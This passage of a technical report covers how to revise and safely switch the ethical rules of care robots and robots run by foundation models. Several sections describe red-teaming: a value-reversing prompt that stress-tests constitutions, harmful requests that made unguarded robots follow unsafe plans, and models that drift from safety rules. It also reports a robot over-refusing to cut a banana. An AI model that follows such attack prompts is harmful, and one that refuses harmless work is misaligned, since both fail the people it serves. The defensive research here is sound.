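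Abrogating a rule does not settle what happens to an unfulfilled duty. *Back to the future* (Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes changes that let a rule's earlier conclusions persist from changes that also block those conclusions. Under the first kind, the robot finishes the wake-up under the old rule. Under the second, it drops the wake-up. The robot was right to try to wake the patient between 12:30 and 12:33, but it has no further duty to do so. Re-evaluating with the clock set to 12:30 applies the new rule retroactively, as if it had been in force when lunch began.

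The centre should abrogate a rule when the physicians have changed their minds, and annul it when it should never have been in force, for example because an intruder uploaded it. After an annulment, staff need to decide which of the rule's effects they can undo. The robot can delete data it collected under a forged rule and cancel unsent messages, but it can't undo waking someone. It should also immediately re-evaluate every patient under the last valid rule set, since a patient may need help that the forged rule happened to provide.

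Annulling a rule complicates the robot's log. *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (Rotolo, 2010) describes models with two timelines, one inside each version of the law and one for how the law itself changes. If the centre annuls the waking rule on Friday, the question of what the robot had to do at 12:32 on Tuesday has two answers. Under Tuesday's rules it had to wake the patient, but under the corrected rules it did not. A log that records only the current rules would make it look as if the robot had broken them. Staff therefore need the original version to judge what the robot did, and the corrected one to decide what the centre owes the patient.

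### Waiting for a safe moment

The simplest way to avoid problems with pending obligations is to switch rules when none are pending. Software engineers have used this idea since 1988, when Kramer and Magee's *A model for change management* examined how to change part of a running system while keeping it consistent and minimizing disruption. Their later paper, *The evolving philosophers problem* (1990), is the standard source for quiescence. A component is quiescent when it has no unfinished exchange with other components, will not start one, and will not be needed in one that another component starts. Engineers can then replace it without leaving another component waiting for a reply.

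Kramer and Magee wanted general rules for changing a system's structure that would work without knowledge of what each component was doing. Changes to ethical rules can't ignore what the robot is doing. Between two attempts to wake a patient, the robot still has an obligation to her, even if it is standing still beside her bed with no messages in transit and its software looks ready for a change. De Sanctis and colleagues therefore distinguish quiescence, which concerns the robot's operation, from the ethics-critical region, in which it has something to put right. The centre should wait until the robot is quiescent and has no pending obligations.

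New obligations can keep arising while the robot waits to switch rules. If it continues to accept them, it may be busy until lunch ends at 1 pm, 27 minutes after the upload. If it accepts none, it waits only until 12:35, when the current wake-up ends, but other patients get no reminders or alerts in the meantime.

In 2007, Yves Vandewoude and colleagues proposed a weaker condition called tranquillity. It allows engineers to replace a component during an exchange if the component isn't handling a request and either hasn't yet taken part in the exchange or won't be needed in it again. For example, a patient asks for food at 3 pm, and the enforcer orders the robot to explain why she can't eat yet. The enforcer is tranquil while the robot is still talking, because it has finished its part in the exchange. The enforcer would not be tranquil during a wake-up if it had to decide at the end of the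 five minutes whether to alert the nurse.

Tranquillity disturbs the system less because other components can keep working, but a busy component may never become tranquil. A component will eventually become quiescent if every exchange ends and the components start no new ones.

Urgent changes may not be able to wait for either condition. If the change adds a duty, the centre can often make it in two steps. Suppose a nurse discovers that when an awake patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, the robot only reminds the patient to eat. After checking for conflicts with the other rules, the centre can immediately add a separate rule that requires an alert, then revise the mealtime rule after lunch. An urgent ban can't be made in two steps, because the robot has to stop the banned action even if it is halfway through. The ban should therefore come with a replacement duty, such as "stop trying to wake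 the patient and alert the nurse now".

### Computing the transition

Engineers can have a program work out how to get from the old rules to the new ones instead of waiting for a suitable moment to switch. Nahabedian and colleagues developed such a method in *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers*. A discrete event controller chooses a robot's high-level actions in response to events, such as arriving at a location. Engineers supply a model of the robot's surroundings and a set of goals, and a synthesis program constructs a controller that achieves the goals under any sequence of events the model allows.

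For an update, the program constructs a controller that takes over from the old one and then decides when to make three changes: stop following the old goals, start following the new ones, and load any new software. It has to satisfy four conditions:

1. The robot follows the old goals until the controller stops them.
2. The robot obeys a transition requirement, written Θ, throughout.
3. The robot follows the new goals from the moment the controller starts them.
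4. All three changes eventually happen.

The usual choice for Θ is □(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted), where □ means "at every moment". In words, the controller must not stop the old goals before it starts the new ones, so at least one set always applies.

Nobody knows exactly what the robot will be doing when the computation finishes, so the new controller includes a plan for every state the old one could be in. A function selects the right starting point at the moment of the swap.

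*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) applies the method to drones. In one example, a drone is carrying two packages to location C when its operators change the destinations and forbid it to carry three packages at once. The drone has to pick up another package at C, and the new goals don't allow it to leave the first two there, so it would end up carrying three if it switched immediately. The controller therefore switches to the new goals only after the drone has delivered both packages and collected the third.

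The original method handled only safety properties, but a patrol also has liveness goals, such as visiting each area repeatedly. Zudaire and colleagues extended the method to cover these goals. By default, their controller drops the old liveness goals at the switch, because otherwise a drone could never abandon a delivery. Engineers who want to keep a goal can write it into Θ.

The default would be risky for the mealtime rule, even though a five-minute limit is formally a safety property. The old rules bind the controller only until it stops them. If it stopped them at 12:33, the robot would no longer have to alert anyone at 12:35. The centre could prevent this with the requirement

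Θ = □(stopOld ⇒ ¬WakePending),

which lets the controller stop the old rules only when no order to wake a patient is pending. This is the policy of finishing under the old rule. A different Θ could let the controller stop earlier if the robot has already told the nurse about every affected patient.

Zudaire and colleagues tested four mission changes in flight, two of them with a real quadcopter.

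| Change of mission | Aircraft | Locations in the model | Time to compute the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol new areas, with new no-fly zones | Real quadcopter | 163 | 7.4 seconds |
| Map half of the planned area because the battery is draining too fast | Simulated aeroplane | 1,251 | 1.8 seconds |
| Stop a fire lookout and inspect one area closely | Simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 36.8 seconds |
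| Descend from a high patrol and search for red objects | Real quadcopter | 48 | 15 seconds |

A laptop on the ground computed each update while the aircraft continued its old mission. The original missions had taken between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds to compute, and the updates took roughly 4 to 120 times as long. Even the slowest update would be fast enough for a clinical rule that takes days to approve. But these missions had only a few goals each, and computing an update for a ward with many patients and deadlines might take much longer. The researchers also checked the resulting flights only informally.

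The fire mission also shows why Θ must be written carefully. The drone stopped its old mission immediately, flew on to the next location, and reset its list of places to visit before starting the new mission. It then made an unrequested full turn on the spot before loading the new software, which the controller could do because no requirement forbade it. A turn in mid-air is harmless, but a similar gap in a care robot's requirements might let it open a patient's door, which could cause harm. During a switch, the centre could restrict the robot to a short list of actions, such as standing still and calling staff.

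### Inheriting unfinished duties

Live synthesis, the method of Finkbeiner and colleagues, does the opposite by default. The new controller must meet its own goals and also finish any duties the old one left undone. Their example is a satellite that relays data from several research stations on Mars. If one station breaks down, engineers need a new controller that no longer waits for its data. They can't simply restart the satellite with new goals, because another station may still be waiting for an instruction that the old controller was due to send.

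To specify this, they extended linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens "always", "eventually" or "next". In their version, LiveLTL, the old goals create no new duties after the switch, but the new controller must still fulfil existing ones. For example, "answer every request" stops applying to new requests, but the robot still has to answer those it received before the switch. An open-ended ban such as "never wake a patient in REM sleep" ends with the old rules, so the centre has to repeat it in the new rules to keep it.

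An obligation monitor tracks the system's outstanding duties. For the care robot, it might show "wake the patient in room 4 or alert the nurse" from 12:30 until one of these happens. Engineers can then compute either an update for the current duties or a universal update that works no matter when the switch happens.

Finkbeiner and colleagues tried both on standard examples, and all the universal updates between robot missions were possible. Inheriting the duties added little computing time. For the relay satellite, adding a second station took 17.2 seconds with the inherited duties and 16.3 without them. However, the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goals, as it does for ordinary synthesis, so large rule sets could take too long to compute.

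Inheritance is the safer default for a care robot, because dropping a duty can leave a patient without help and nobody will notice. But it does not suit every duty. If someone has withdrawn consent to share her data, a new controller that inherits an earlier order to send it would have to violate her wishes.

### When no safe transition exists

Sometimes the synthesis program proves that no controller can make the switch. This can happen when the robot can't follow both rule sets at once. In another example from Zudaire and colleagues, a drone patrols the left side of an area and must keep out of the right side, where people are working. Its operators then reverse the two sides. Wherever the drone is, it breaks either the old no-fly rule or the new one, so it can't start pursuing the new goals before it stops pursuing the old ones.

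The operators have to allow a period in which neither the old rules nor the new ones apply in full. Removing the transition requirement would let the drone do anything during that period. Zudaire and colleagues instead let it cross only along the bottom edge of the area. In the real flight, the drone stopped its old mission inside the new no-fly zone and started the new one after leaving the zone.

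A care robot would have the same problem if the old rules required it to stay with a sleeping patient during lunch and the new ones banned it from her room. The transition requirement could give it one minute to leave quietly by the shortest route. Somebody has to approve that minute, because the robot will be breaking the new rules until it leaves.

The new rules can also forbid the robot from fulfilling a duty inherited from the old ones. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of an arbiter, a program that controls several users' access to a shared resource. A simple arbiter grants access to each user in turn, whereas a stricter one may grant it only on request. If a turn is still due under the simple arbiter, the stricter one can't provide it without making a grant that nobody requested. Even expanding a strict arbiter from two users to three was possible from only 6 of the 11 combinations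 of open duties. But in every example they tried, an update was possible from at least some states, so waiting may help when no update works from every state.

The body sensor network is a harder case, because waiting would mean continuing to track a patient who has refused. When a program reports that no safe transition exists, the people responsible should decide which rule to break, for how long and with what safeguards before they install the new rules. Otherwise, the robot may get stuck beside a patient's bed.

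### Returning to the old rules

If a new rule set causes trouble, the nurse in charge can restore the last approved one. This restores the rules but not the earlier situation on the ward. Suppose the rule about letting patients sleep took effect at 12:33 and the robot informed the nurse. At 12:40, she restores the old rule. If the robot also reloads the state it saved at the switch, it will find an order to wake the patient by 12:35, now five minutes overdue, and alert the nurse about a patient she already knows is asleep. The robot should instead load the old rules and re-evaluate the patient's current situation, accounting for the messages it has already sent.

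A rollback is therefore another transition, and it may be impossible even if the original switch was easy. Engineers should compute the transitions in both directions before installing a rule set. If there is no safe way back, the centre needs to know this in advance and test the new rules more thoroughly.

The drones that Zudaire and colleagues flew also had a preset fallback controller, to take over if an event occurred that the current controller didn't allow for. A care robot could similarly have a minimal set of rules to fall back on, such as to stop moving, tell the patient that it needs help and call a nurse. This is safer than automatically restoring the previous rules, which may have contained the fault that led to the change. The robot should not be able to roll back to a rule set that the centre has annulled or that a new law has made illegal.

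### Several robots with different rules

A centre with several robots may not be able to update them all at the same time, because one may be charging or out of wireless range. Until all are updated, some robots follow the old rules and others the new ones. Zudaire and colleagues applied their method to a single drone, and they note that many real missions involve several drones.

When some robots have the old rules and others have the new ones, care can fail even if every robot switches correctly. For example, robot A still has the old rule, which allows five minutes for waking a patient. At 12:33 its battery runs low, and it hands the patient over to robot B, which already has the new rule about informing the nurse when lunch begins. Robot B operates as if somebody did this at 12:30, and robot A is no longer responsible for the patient, so no one tells the nurse.

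Engineers can reduce this risk by including the rule version and all pending obligations in every handover. Robot B would then know that the patient's alert is due at 12:35. Before the update begins, they should also check the old and new versions together, covering handovers from old to new and from new to old. These are the only mixed cases if each handover is between two robots and each update finishes before the next starts, because only two versions then exist at a time.

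The centre could also send the new rules to every robot in advance and activate them on all the robots at once when each has confirmed it is ready. This keeps the versions consistent, but one unreachable robot can delay the change for the whole fleet. For a routine change, the centre can wait or update one ward at a time, as long as robots that share patients change together. For an urgent ban, it should activate the rules on every robot it can reach and have staff take the others out of service.

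### Revising rules from observed behaviour

So far, people have decided when a rule needs to change. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2017), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, propose a system that makes this decision itself. One component records when agents obey or break each norm and in what circumstances. Another uses these records to check whether each norm serves the system's overall objectives, and revises those that don't.

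In their example, self-driving cars on a 10 km road must stay below 15 km/h, and the objective is that no car spends more than 35 minutes there. A car that obeys this norm needs at least 40 minutes, so it cannot meet the objective. Raising the limit to 20 km/h allows a car to cross in just over 30 minutes. The system could also apply the old limit only in heavy traffic, but cars would still miss the objective in those conditions.

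Dell'Anna and colleagues classify revisions to a rule by how they change which behaviours violate it. After a relaxation fewer behaviours violate the rule, after a strengthening more do, and any other revision is an alteration. These classes indicate how much checking a revision needs. Strengthening a rule affects guarantees as adding a separate rule would, and relaxing it affects them as removing a rule would. An alteration needs as much rechecking as a relaxation.

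The proposal is preliminary and reports no experiments. It would be harder to apply to the care robot than to traffic. Dell'Anna and colleagues mainly consider norms with fines, which agents can break, so the records include what happens when agents obey and when they don't. An enforcer, however, is meant to prevent violations. If the robot always wakes a patient for lunch unless she is in REM sleep, its records can't be used to tell whether she would have been better off left asleep at other times.

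The choice of objective matters just as much. A system that measures only how many patients eat on time would score better by waking people more insistently, because its data don't include lost sleep. An automatic revision could also arrive during lunch and affect pending obligations like any other change. For now, the centre could let such a system adjust time limits within the range its engineers have already verified, with each change taking effect after lunch. Any other revision should go to the physicians as a suggestion, with the records that led to it.

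## Changing rules written in plain language for robots run by foundation models

The rules discussed so far are formal enough for a program to execute. Some newer robots get their plans from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on huge collections of text and images. One type, the vision-language model, produces a plan from camera images and instructions, and other software turns the plan into movement. Such a robot can take its ethical rules in plain English, and it could receive the rule about REM sleep in three ways.

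| Where the text goes | How it affects the robot | What can go wrong after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's instructions | The model reads the rule along with the task and writes a plan | The model overlooks or misreads the rule |
| A "constitution", a list of rules for judging actions | A model compares each proposed action with the list and rejects violations | The model rejects harmless actions or accepts harmful ones |
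| The input to a translator | A second model turns the rule into formal constraints, and a program enforces them | The constraints differ from what the physicians meant |

In each case, changing a rule means editing text. The edit takes a minute and needs no programmer, but it comes with no proof of its effect. When the physicians delete the formal REM clause, engineers can list the cases that change. If the physicians instead delete the sentence "do not wake patients in REM sleep" from a prompt, the robot might start waking those patients, carry on as before because the model avoids waking people anyway, or start disturbing patients who are only resting.

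The model may also stop following a rule that nobody has edited. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether language models directing humanoid robots keep following safety rules during long interactions. It notes that simple monitoring programs can easily enforce limits with a clear threshold, such as stopping when a person is within half a metre. The centre should therefore keep such limits out of the prompt and use plain language for rules that require judgement.

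### Generating and amending a constitution

In Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a Google DeepMind team had a model write the rules itself. They wanted to cover common-sense dangers that are too numerous to list by hand, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Their method has four steps:

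1. Take a frame from a video of a robot or person doing an everyday task.
2. Ask a vision-language model how to make the scene more dangerous, for example by adding a small child or a chainsaw, and have an image generator make the change.
3. Ask the model to invent several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Cutting through a table leg with the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler.
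4. Have the model write rules against the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

Another program can then merge thousands of rules into a shorter constitution. It adds a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule causes no ethical conflict.

The team also used injury reports from about 100 hospitals in the United States. A model turned these into scenarios for test questions, such as a school caretaker who has just mopped a hallway and is about to leave without putting up warning signs. The method can derive rules from such reports, but the robot constitutions in the tests used only rules from the images.

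To amend a rule, a language model generates a situation in which the rule gives a bad result, then rewrites the rule to handle it. It repeats this until it finds no more such situations or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, a robot that must never injure a human might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the model adds that the robot should minimise harm overall. Similarly, "never wake a sleeping patient" might gain an exception for a patient whose blood sugar is falling. Experts use a similar process to write exception clauses for SLEEC rules, but here the model both finds the problem and rewrites the rule.

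Amended rules tend to become general and wordy. One constitution of 128 rules grew from about 12,500 characters to 298,000 after ten rounds of amendment, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before use and adapt it to the site. A factory might want robots to freeze near people, for instance, while a hospital needs them to keep working. But few physicians would have time to review a text that long after each edit.

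### Scores with and without a constitution

The team tested constitutions on a collection of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and proposes an action. The model decides whether the action is undesirable or, if it has been given a constitution, whether the action violates that constitution. The score is the percentage of answers that match people's judgements.

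A second test of each constitution used a prompt that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. This simulates a model with bad values. The following scores are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended 10 times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
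| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended 5 times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 128 generated rules, amended once | 80.6% | 64.4% | 72.5% |
| 128 generated rules, amended 10 times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline result, 84.3% in the last row, averages the two tests. In the normal test, the same constitution improved the result by only 4.1 percentage points over having none. The comparison also slightly favours constitutions, because Sermanet and colleagues consider the question about undesirable actions more ambiguous. Constitutions help most when the model's own values are bad, because a specific rule leaves less for the model to decide.

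The table also shows that a reasonable edit can make a set of rules perform worse. One round of amendments lowered the normal score of the 128 rules by five points, although ten rounds raised it by two. Asimov's laws did worse after ten rounds than before. These effects would have been hard to predict by reading the rules.

The same text can also affect two models differently. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. That part of the benchmark has only 319 proposed actions, so each difference is seven answers at most and could be chance. Even so, the centre shouldn't assume that rules it has tested on one model will work on another.

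In live trials over video, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. The team considers the first refusal an error and the egg a moral question on which people disagree. It says its constitutions are for research and not for robots that need safety guarantees.

### Newer benchmarks and models

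Both the models and the tests have improved since then. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts: written scenarios from injury reports, images that test whether a model stays within a robot's physical limits, and videos in which a danger develops. According to *ARC* (2026), the major models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all had violation rates of at least 30% when they had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together.

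In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a new family of robot models. Its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, reasons about the scene and passes instructions to a model that controls the motors. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), an article on a software vendor's blog, gives the following scores, which it attributes to DeepMind.

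| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

If these figures are right, the best planners now follow most written safety instructions. A score of 97.9% still means about one failure in 48 cases, and 93.0% means about one in 14. DeepMind produced the figures for its own product, and they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 results because the tests differ.

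The release also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The announcement gives no scores for it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that benchmarks still don't measure the total time a real robot takes to respond to a danger. This matters for a rule with a deadline, because a correct answer can come too late.

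*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official documentation for the new planner, prohibits safety-critical uses, including in healthcare. On its safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, DeepMind describes stopping near people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The rehabilitation centre therefore could not use this model for its hypoglycaemia alert.

### Translating plain rules into logic

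RoboGuard combines plain-language rules with formal enforcement. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed it to check the plans of a robot that a language model directs. Before the robot starts, a designer provides general rules, such as "do not harm others", and a list of the robot's commands. RoboGuard then works as follows:

1. The robot's mapping software records the places, objects and people it has found and how they connect.
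2. A separate language model reads the rules and the map, reasons through each rule in turn, and writes constraints in linear temporal logic. It never sees the user's request, so the request can't influence the constraints.
3. A program joins all the constraints into one formula, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and".
4. The program converts the formula into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it, action by action. If the plan satisfies the formula, the robot carries it out. If not, the program replaces it with behaviour that does.

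Suppose the care robot has the rule "let patients rest", and its map shows a patient in REM sleep in room 4. The model might write □¬wake(patient_4), which means "never wake patient 4". If the planner proposes waking her for lunch, the program blocks the plan.

Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the robot always gets a plan that satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. The proof still holds after every edit to the rules, because it applies to any formula of the required kind. But it doesn't show that the formula captures what the rules mean. If the physicians change the rule to "let patients rest unless their health requires waking them", the formula depends on whether the model counts a diabetic patient's lunch as a health requirement, and the program will enforce the formula either way.

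Engineers also can't examine the final formula in advance, because the model writes a new one as the map changes. In one trial the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard produced no constraints until the robot found a person, when it added one. A mapping error can therefore remove a protection, and Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as a limitation. The formulas describe the order of events without measuring time, so the mealtime rule's five-minute limit would need a different formal language.

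Most of the tests used requests designed to make a robot cause harm. In simulation, the most effective type of request made the unprotected robot carry out unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. On a real wheeled robot given 35 harmful requests, the rate fell from 100% to zero. RoboGuard didn't block any harmless tasks in either setting.

The remaining failures came from the translation. For example, the model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. In a separate test in simulated offices, the failure rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model wrote constraints without reasoning step by step. Changing the model's translation instructions can therefore matter as much as changing the rules.

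The researchers tried two other rule sets in simulation. For a disaster-response robot, they dropped the privacy rule and used "do not obstruct first responders" and "avoid hazardous areas". For a construction robot, they kept the rules on privacy and harm to others but let it enter hazardous areas. Only one unsafe plan got through, a rate of 2.5%.

This is evidence that designers can adapt RoboGuard by editing text, but the researchers tested each rule set only on behaviours that its rules addressed. They didn't test whether the disaster robot, which no longer had a rule against harming people, would still refuse to drive into someone. They also chose the rules before the robot started, so the tests don't cover editing the rules during a task.

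If several components read the same rules, a single edit affects them all. In *LEASH* (2026), a planner and three safety gates share one written policy. This prevents them from following different versions, but a badly worded edit can weaken all four at once.

### Testing an edit

When engineers can't prove what an edit does, they can run the same test cases with the old text and the new text, which software developers call regression testing. Each of the centre's cases would include a map, sensor readings, the patient's condition and a response that clinicians have agreed is correct.

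The engineers should compare the answers case by case. Suppose the old text gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and the new text gets 960. The gain of 10 could come from fixing 40 cases and breaking 30. If an edit were equally likely to fix or break a case, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 28% of the time. If one of the broken cases is an at-risk patient who no longer gets a nurse, the centre should reject the edit even if the new text gets more cases right overall.

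Some test cases should be unrelated to the edit. If the physicians delete the sentence about REM sleep, for example, the robot should still give the same answer to a relative who asks for medical data. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the engineers should first run these cases twice with the old text. If 5 of 500 unrelated answers differ between those runs, but 40 differ between the old and new texts, the edit probably has side effects. The engineers can then restore or remove one sentence at a time to find the cause.

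With a system like RoboGuard, the engineers can compare the two texts more exactly. They can generate formulas from both texts for a stored set of ward maps, then use a program to check whether each pair permits the same plans. This shows what changed for those maps, provided that the translator produces the same formulas again on the ward.

The number of tests limits what they can show. Suppose the new text passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

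p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, because a robot with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. After n tests with no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

A bound of 1% may not be good enough. If the robot makes 20 mealtime decisions a day, a 1% failure rate means a mistake every five days on average. The bound also holds only under these conditions:

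- **The same text.** Any edit requires new tests. If the engineers reword a rule because it failed some cases, they also need fresh cases, since they have fitted the new wording to the old ones.
- **The same model.** The evidence can expire even if nobody touches the rules. Utomo reports that Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 came out in April 2026 and that its preview version was due to shut down on 31 August.
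- **The same distribution of cases.** If only 2% of the cases involve an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia, 300 tests contain about six of them. Six successes give an upper bound of 39% for that group, so the centre should test dangerous situations separately.
- **Independent tests.** Three hundred rewordings of ten situations provide much less evidence than 300 different situations.

By the same calculation, RoboGuard's 35 successes on a real robot give an upper bound of about 8% on its failure rate. This bound is optimistic because the 35 requests covered only seven harmful behaviours, each worded in five ways.

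### When to use plain language

The best argument for plain-language rules is that they can cover situations nobody foresaw. The formal mealtime rule has no clause for a patient who is choking or whose lunch contains something she is allergic to. A model given the rule "keep patients safe at meals" might recognise both dangers. Feng and colleagues found that gaps were the most common fault in formal rule sets, even after careful review. Nurses can also read and criticise a plain sentence without learning a formal notation.

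The drawback is that the centre can only estimate statistically how often the robot will follow the rule. A formal rule can be wrong too, but engineers can find every case in which it requires the wrong action and prove that a correction works. With a plain-language rule, the same patient in the same condition might get a nurse one day and a reminder the next.

For the rehabilitation robot, the centre should keep formal rules for duties such as the hypoglycaemia alert and use plain-language rules only to choose among the actions that the enforcer permits. Editing the plain-language rules then can't make the robot do anything the formal rules forbid. The enforcer must also be able to override the model when a duty has to be carried out, so that a sentence such as "do not disturb staff at lunch" can't block an urgent alert.

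Under this arrangement, the model couldn't correct a faulty formal rule, such as the mealtime rule read as a chain, even if it recognised that an awake patient at risk needs a nurse. The centre could therefore let the model request extra calls to staff but never cancel one. A bad edit might then cause more false alarms, which nurses would notice and could count.

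## Updating the assurance case and meeting the law

Before the rehabilitation centre activates a new rule set, it has to satisfy people who didn't run the checks, such as its managers and government inspectors. Engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or ethical for a stated use. The case has to include the proofs, the reasons the proved properties matter, and the grounds for believing the assumptions behind the proofs.

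### A small assurance case for the care robot

An assurance case begins with a top claim and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language with different symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions.

The top claim for the care robot could be "With rule set 12, the robot is acceptably safe and ethical when it looks after patients at lunch." The claim includes the version number because the evidence covers only those rules. If the centre uses the last-match reading and has made the hypoglycaemia alert a separate fixed rule, the top claim depends on six narrower claims.

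| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Movement:** the robot stops before it hits anyone | Proof about the safety layer; braking tests | The person is standing still; no other software controls the motors |
| **Emergencies:** the robot alerts a nurse about every at-risk patient | Proof from the fixed rule; message tests | The smartwatch detects low glucose; staff notice a broken watch |
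| **Attention:** the robot reminds or wakes every patient who isn't ready, or tells a nurse | Proof from the mealtime rule; tests on a simulated ward | No more than two patients need waking at once |
| **Sleep:** the robot never wakes a patient in REM sleep | Proof from the REM clause; tests of sleep detection | The watch recognises REM sleep |
| **Consistency:** the rules don't conflict | Report from a conflict checker | The engineers described the events correctly |
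| **Judgement:** the rules balance patients' interests reasonably | Physicians' signatures; notes from talks with patients | The patients' treatment hasn't changed |

Someone also has to argue that these six claims are enough to show that the robot is safe, because a centre that had never considered food allergies could support all six and still have a dangerous robot.

### Deleting the REM clause

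When the physicians delete the REM clause, the robot starts waking patients who are in REM sleep and not at risk. The engineers then review each claim in the assurance case.

| Claim | What happens to it | What the engineers need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The proof still holds, but an assumption may not | Check what happens when a patient wakes and sits up suddenly |
| Emergencies | The proof still holds, but an assumption may not | Find another way to notice broken watches |
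| Attention | The claim still follows from the shorter rule | Repeat the ward tests with more patients to wake |
| Sleep | The claim is now false | Withdraw it and argue for a replacement |
| Consistency | The report covers the old rules | Run the checker again |
| Judgement | The signatures approve the old rules | Get new signatures, with reasons |

The broken watches are the hardest problem to spot. Under the old rule, the robot told the nurse about each patient in REM sleep. If she looked in on them, she could also see whether their watch had run out of battery. Under the new rule, the robot wakes these patients itself, so the nurse might not visit. The emergency claim had relied on her visits, but rerunning the proofs would not reveal this because none of them included the visits.

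Workload is a problem for the attention claim. Suppose waking a patient takes two minutes, including the journey between rooms. The robot can wake two patients within the five-minute limit, but waking three would take six minutes. Deleting the REM clause makes it more likely that the robot will have three patients to wake at once. The claim remains true because the robot alerts the nurse about anyone it can't wake in time, but she may now get several alerts at once and answer each more slowly.

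New evidence can't support the sleep claim. The centre could replace it with "the robot disturbs patients' sleep only as much as their treatment requires". This new claim needs clinical evidence that late meals harm these patients more than interrupted sleep does. If the physicians can't provide any, the top claim loses part of its support, even though every remaining proof is correct.

If the engineers record both the rules and the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, a program can mark the claims that a rule change affects. Some changes need less tracing. *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots* (Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi, 2019) connects assurance cases with refinement, a technique for developing a model in steps that preserve what engineers have already proved. Adding a separate rule can be such a step, but deleting the REM clause can't.

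### What to record

The robot's log records which rule version was in force at each action, but after an incident, investigators also need to know why someone thought those rules were acceptable. A record of that reasoning for the REM clause could look like this.

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule version | Set 13 replaces set 12, with the exact difference between the files | Shows what changed |
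| Reason | Physicians found that late lunches were destabilising patients' glucose | Lets later reviewers judge whether the reason still applies |
| Approvers | Two clinicians and one engineer, with their digital signatures | Shows who took responsibility |
| Checks | Conflict check, proofs and ward tests, with the tool versions and results | Lets another engineer repeat them |
| Assurance case | Sleep claim replaced; daily battery check added for watches | Shows which arguments the centre gave up |
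| Activation | Robot A on 3 March at 14:05, robot B at 14:20, no pending obligations | Connects each action to the rules in force at the time |

The record should also include failed checks. If the first draft of set 13 caused a conflict and the record leaves this out, the next person to edit the rule could make the same mistake.

The activation time has to come from the robot. If the administrator uploads a file at 14:00 while robot B is charging, and robot B doesn't activate it until 14:20, a record of the upload alone would show the wrong rules for those 20 minutes.

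### Updating evidence during operation

Some of the evidence in an assurance case becomes outdated even if nobody changes a rule. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed connecting the argument to data from the working system, so that engineers can see when a claim is losing its support and respond before an accident. They illustrated the idea with an aviation example and set out what a formal version would need, but did not evaluate a finished system.

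Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues built working software on a similar idea in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2018). Before deployment, engineers using their method, ENTRUST, verify the program that controls adaptation and write an argument with gaps for evidence about the current configuration. When a component fails or the workload changes during operation, the program checks the possible configurations against the requirements and chooses one that meets them. The results of that check fill the gaps in the argument.

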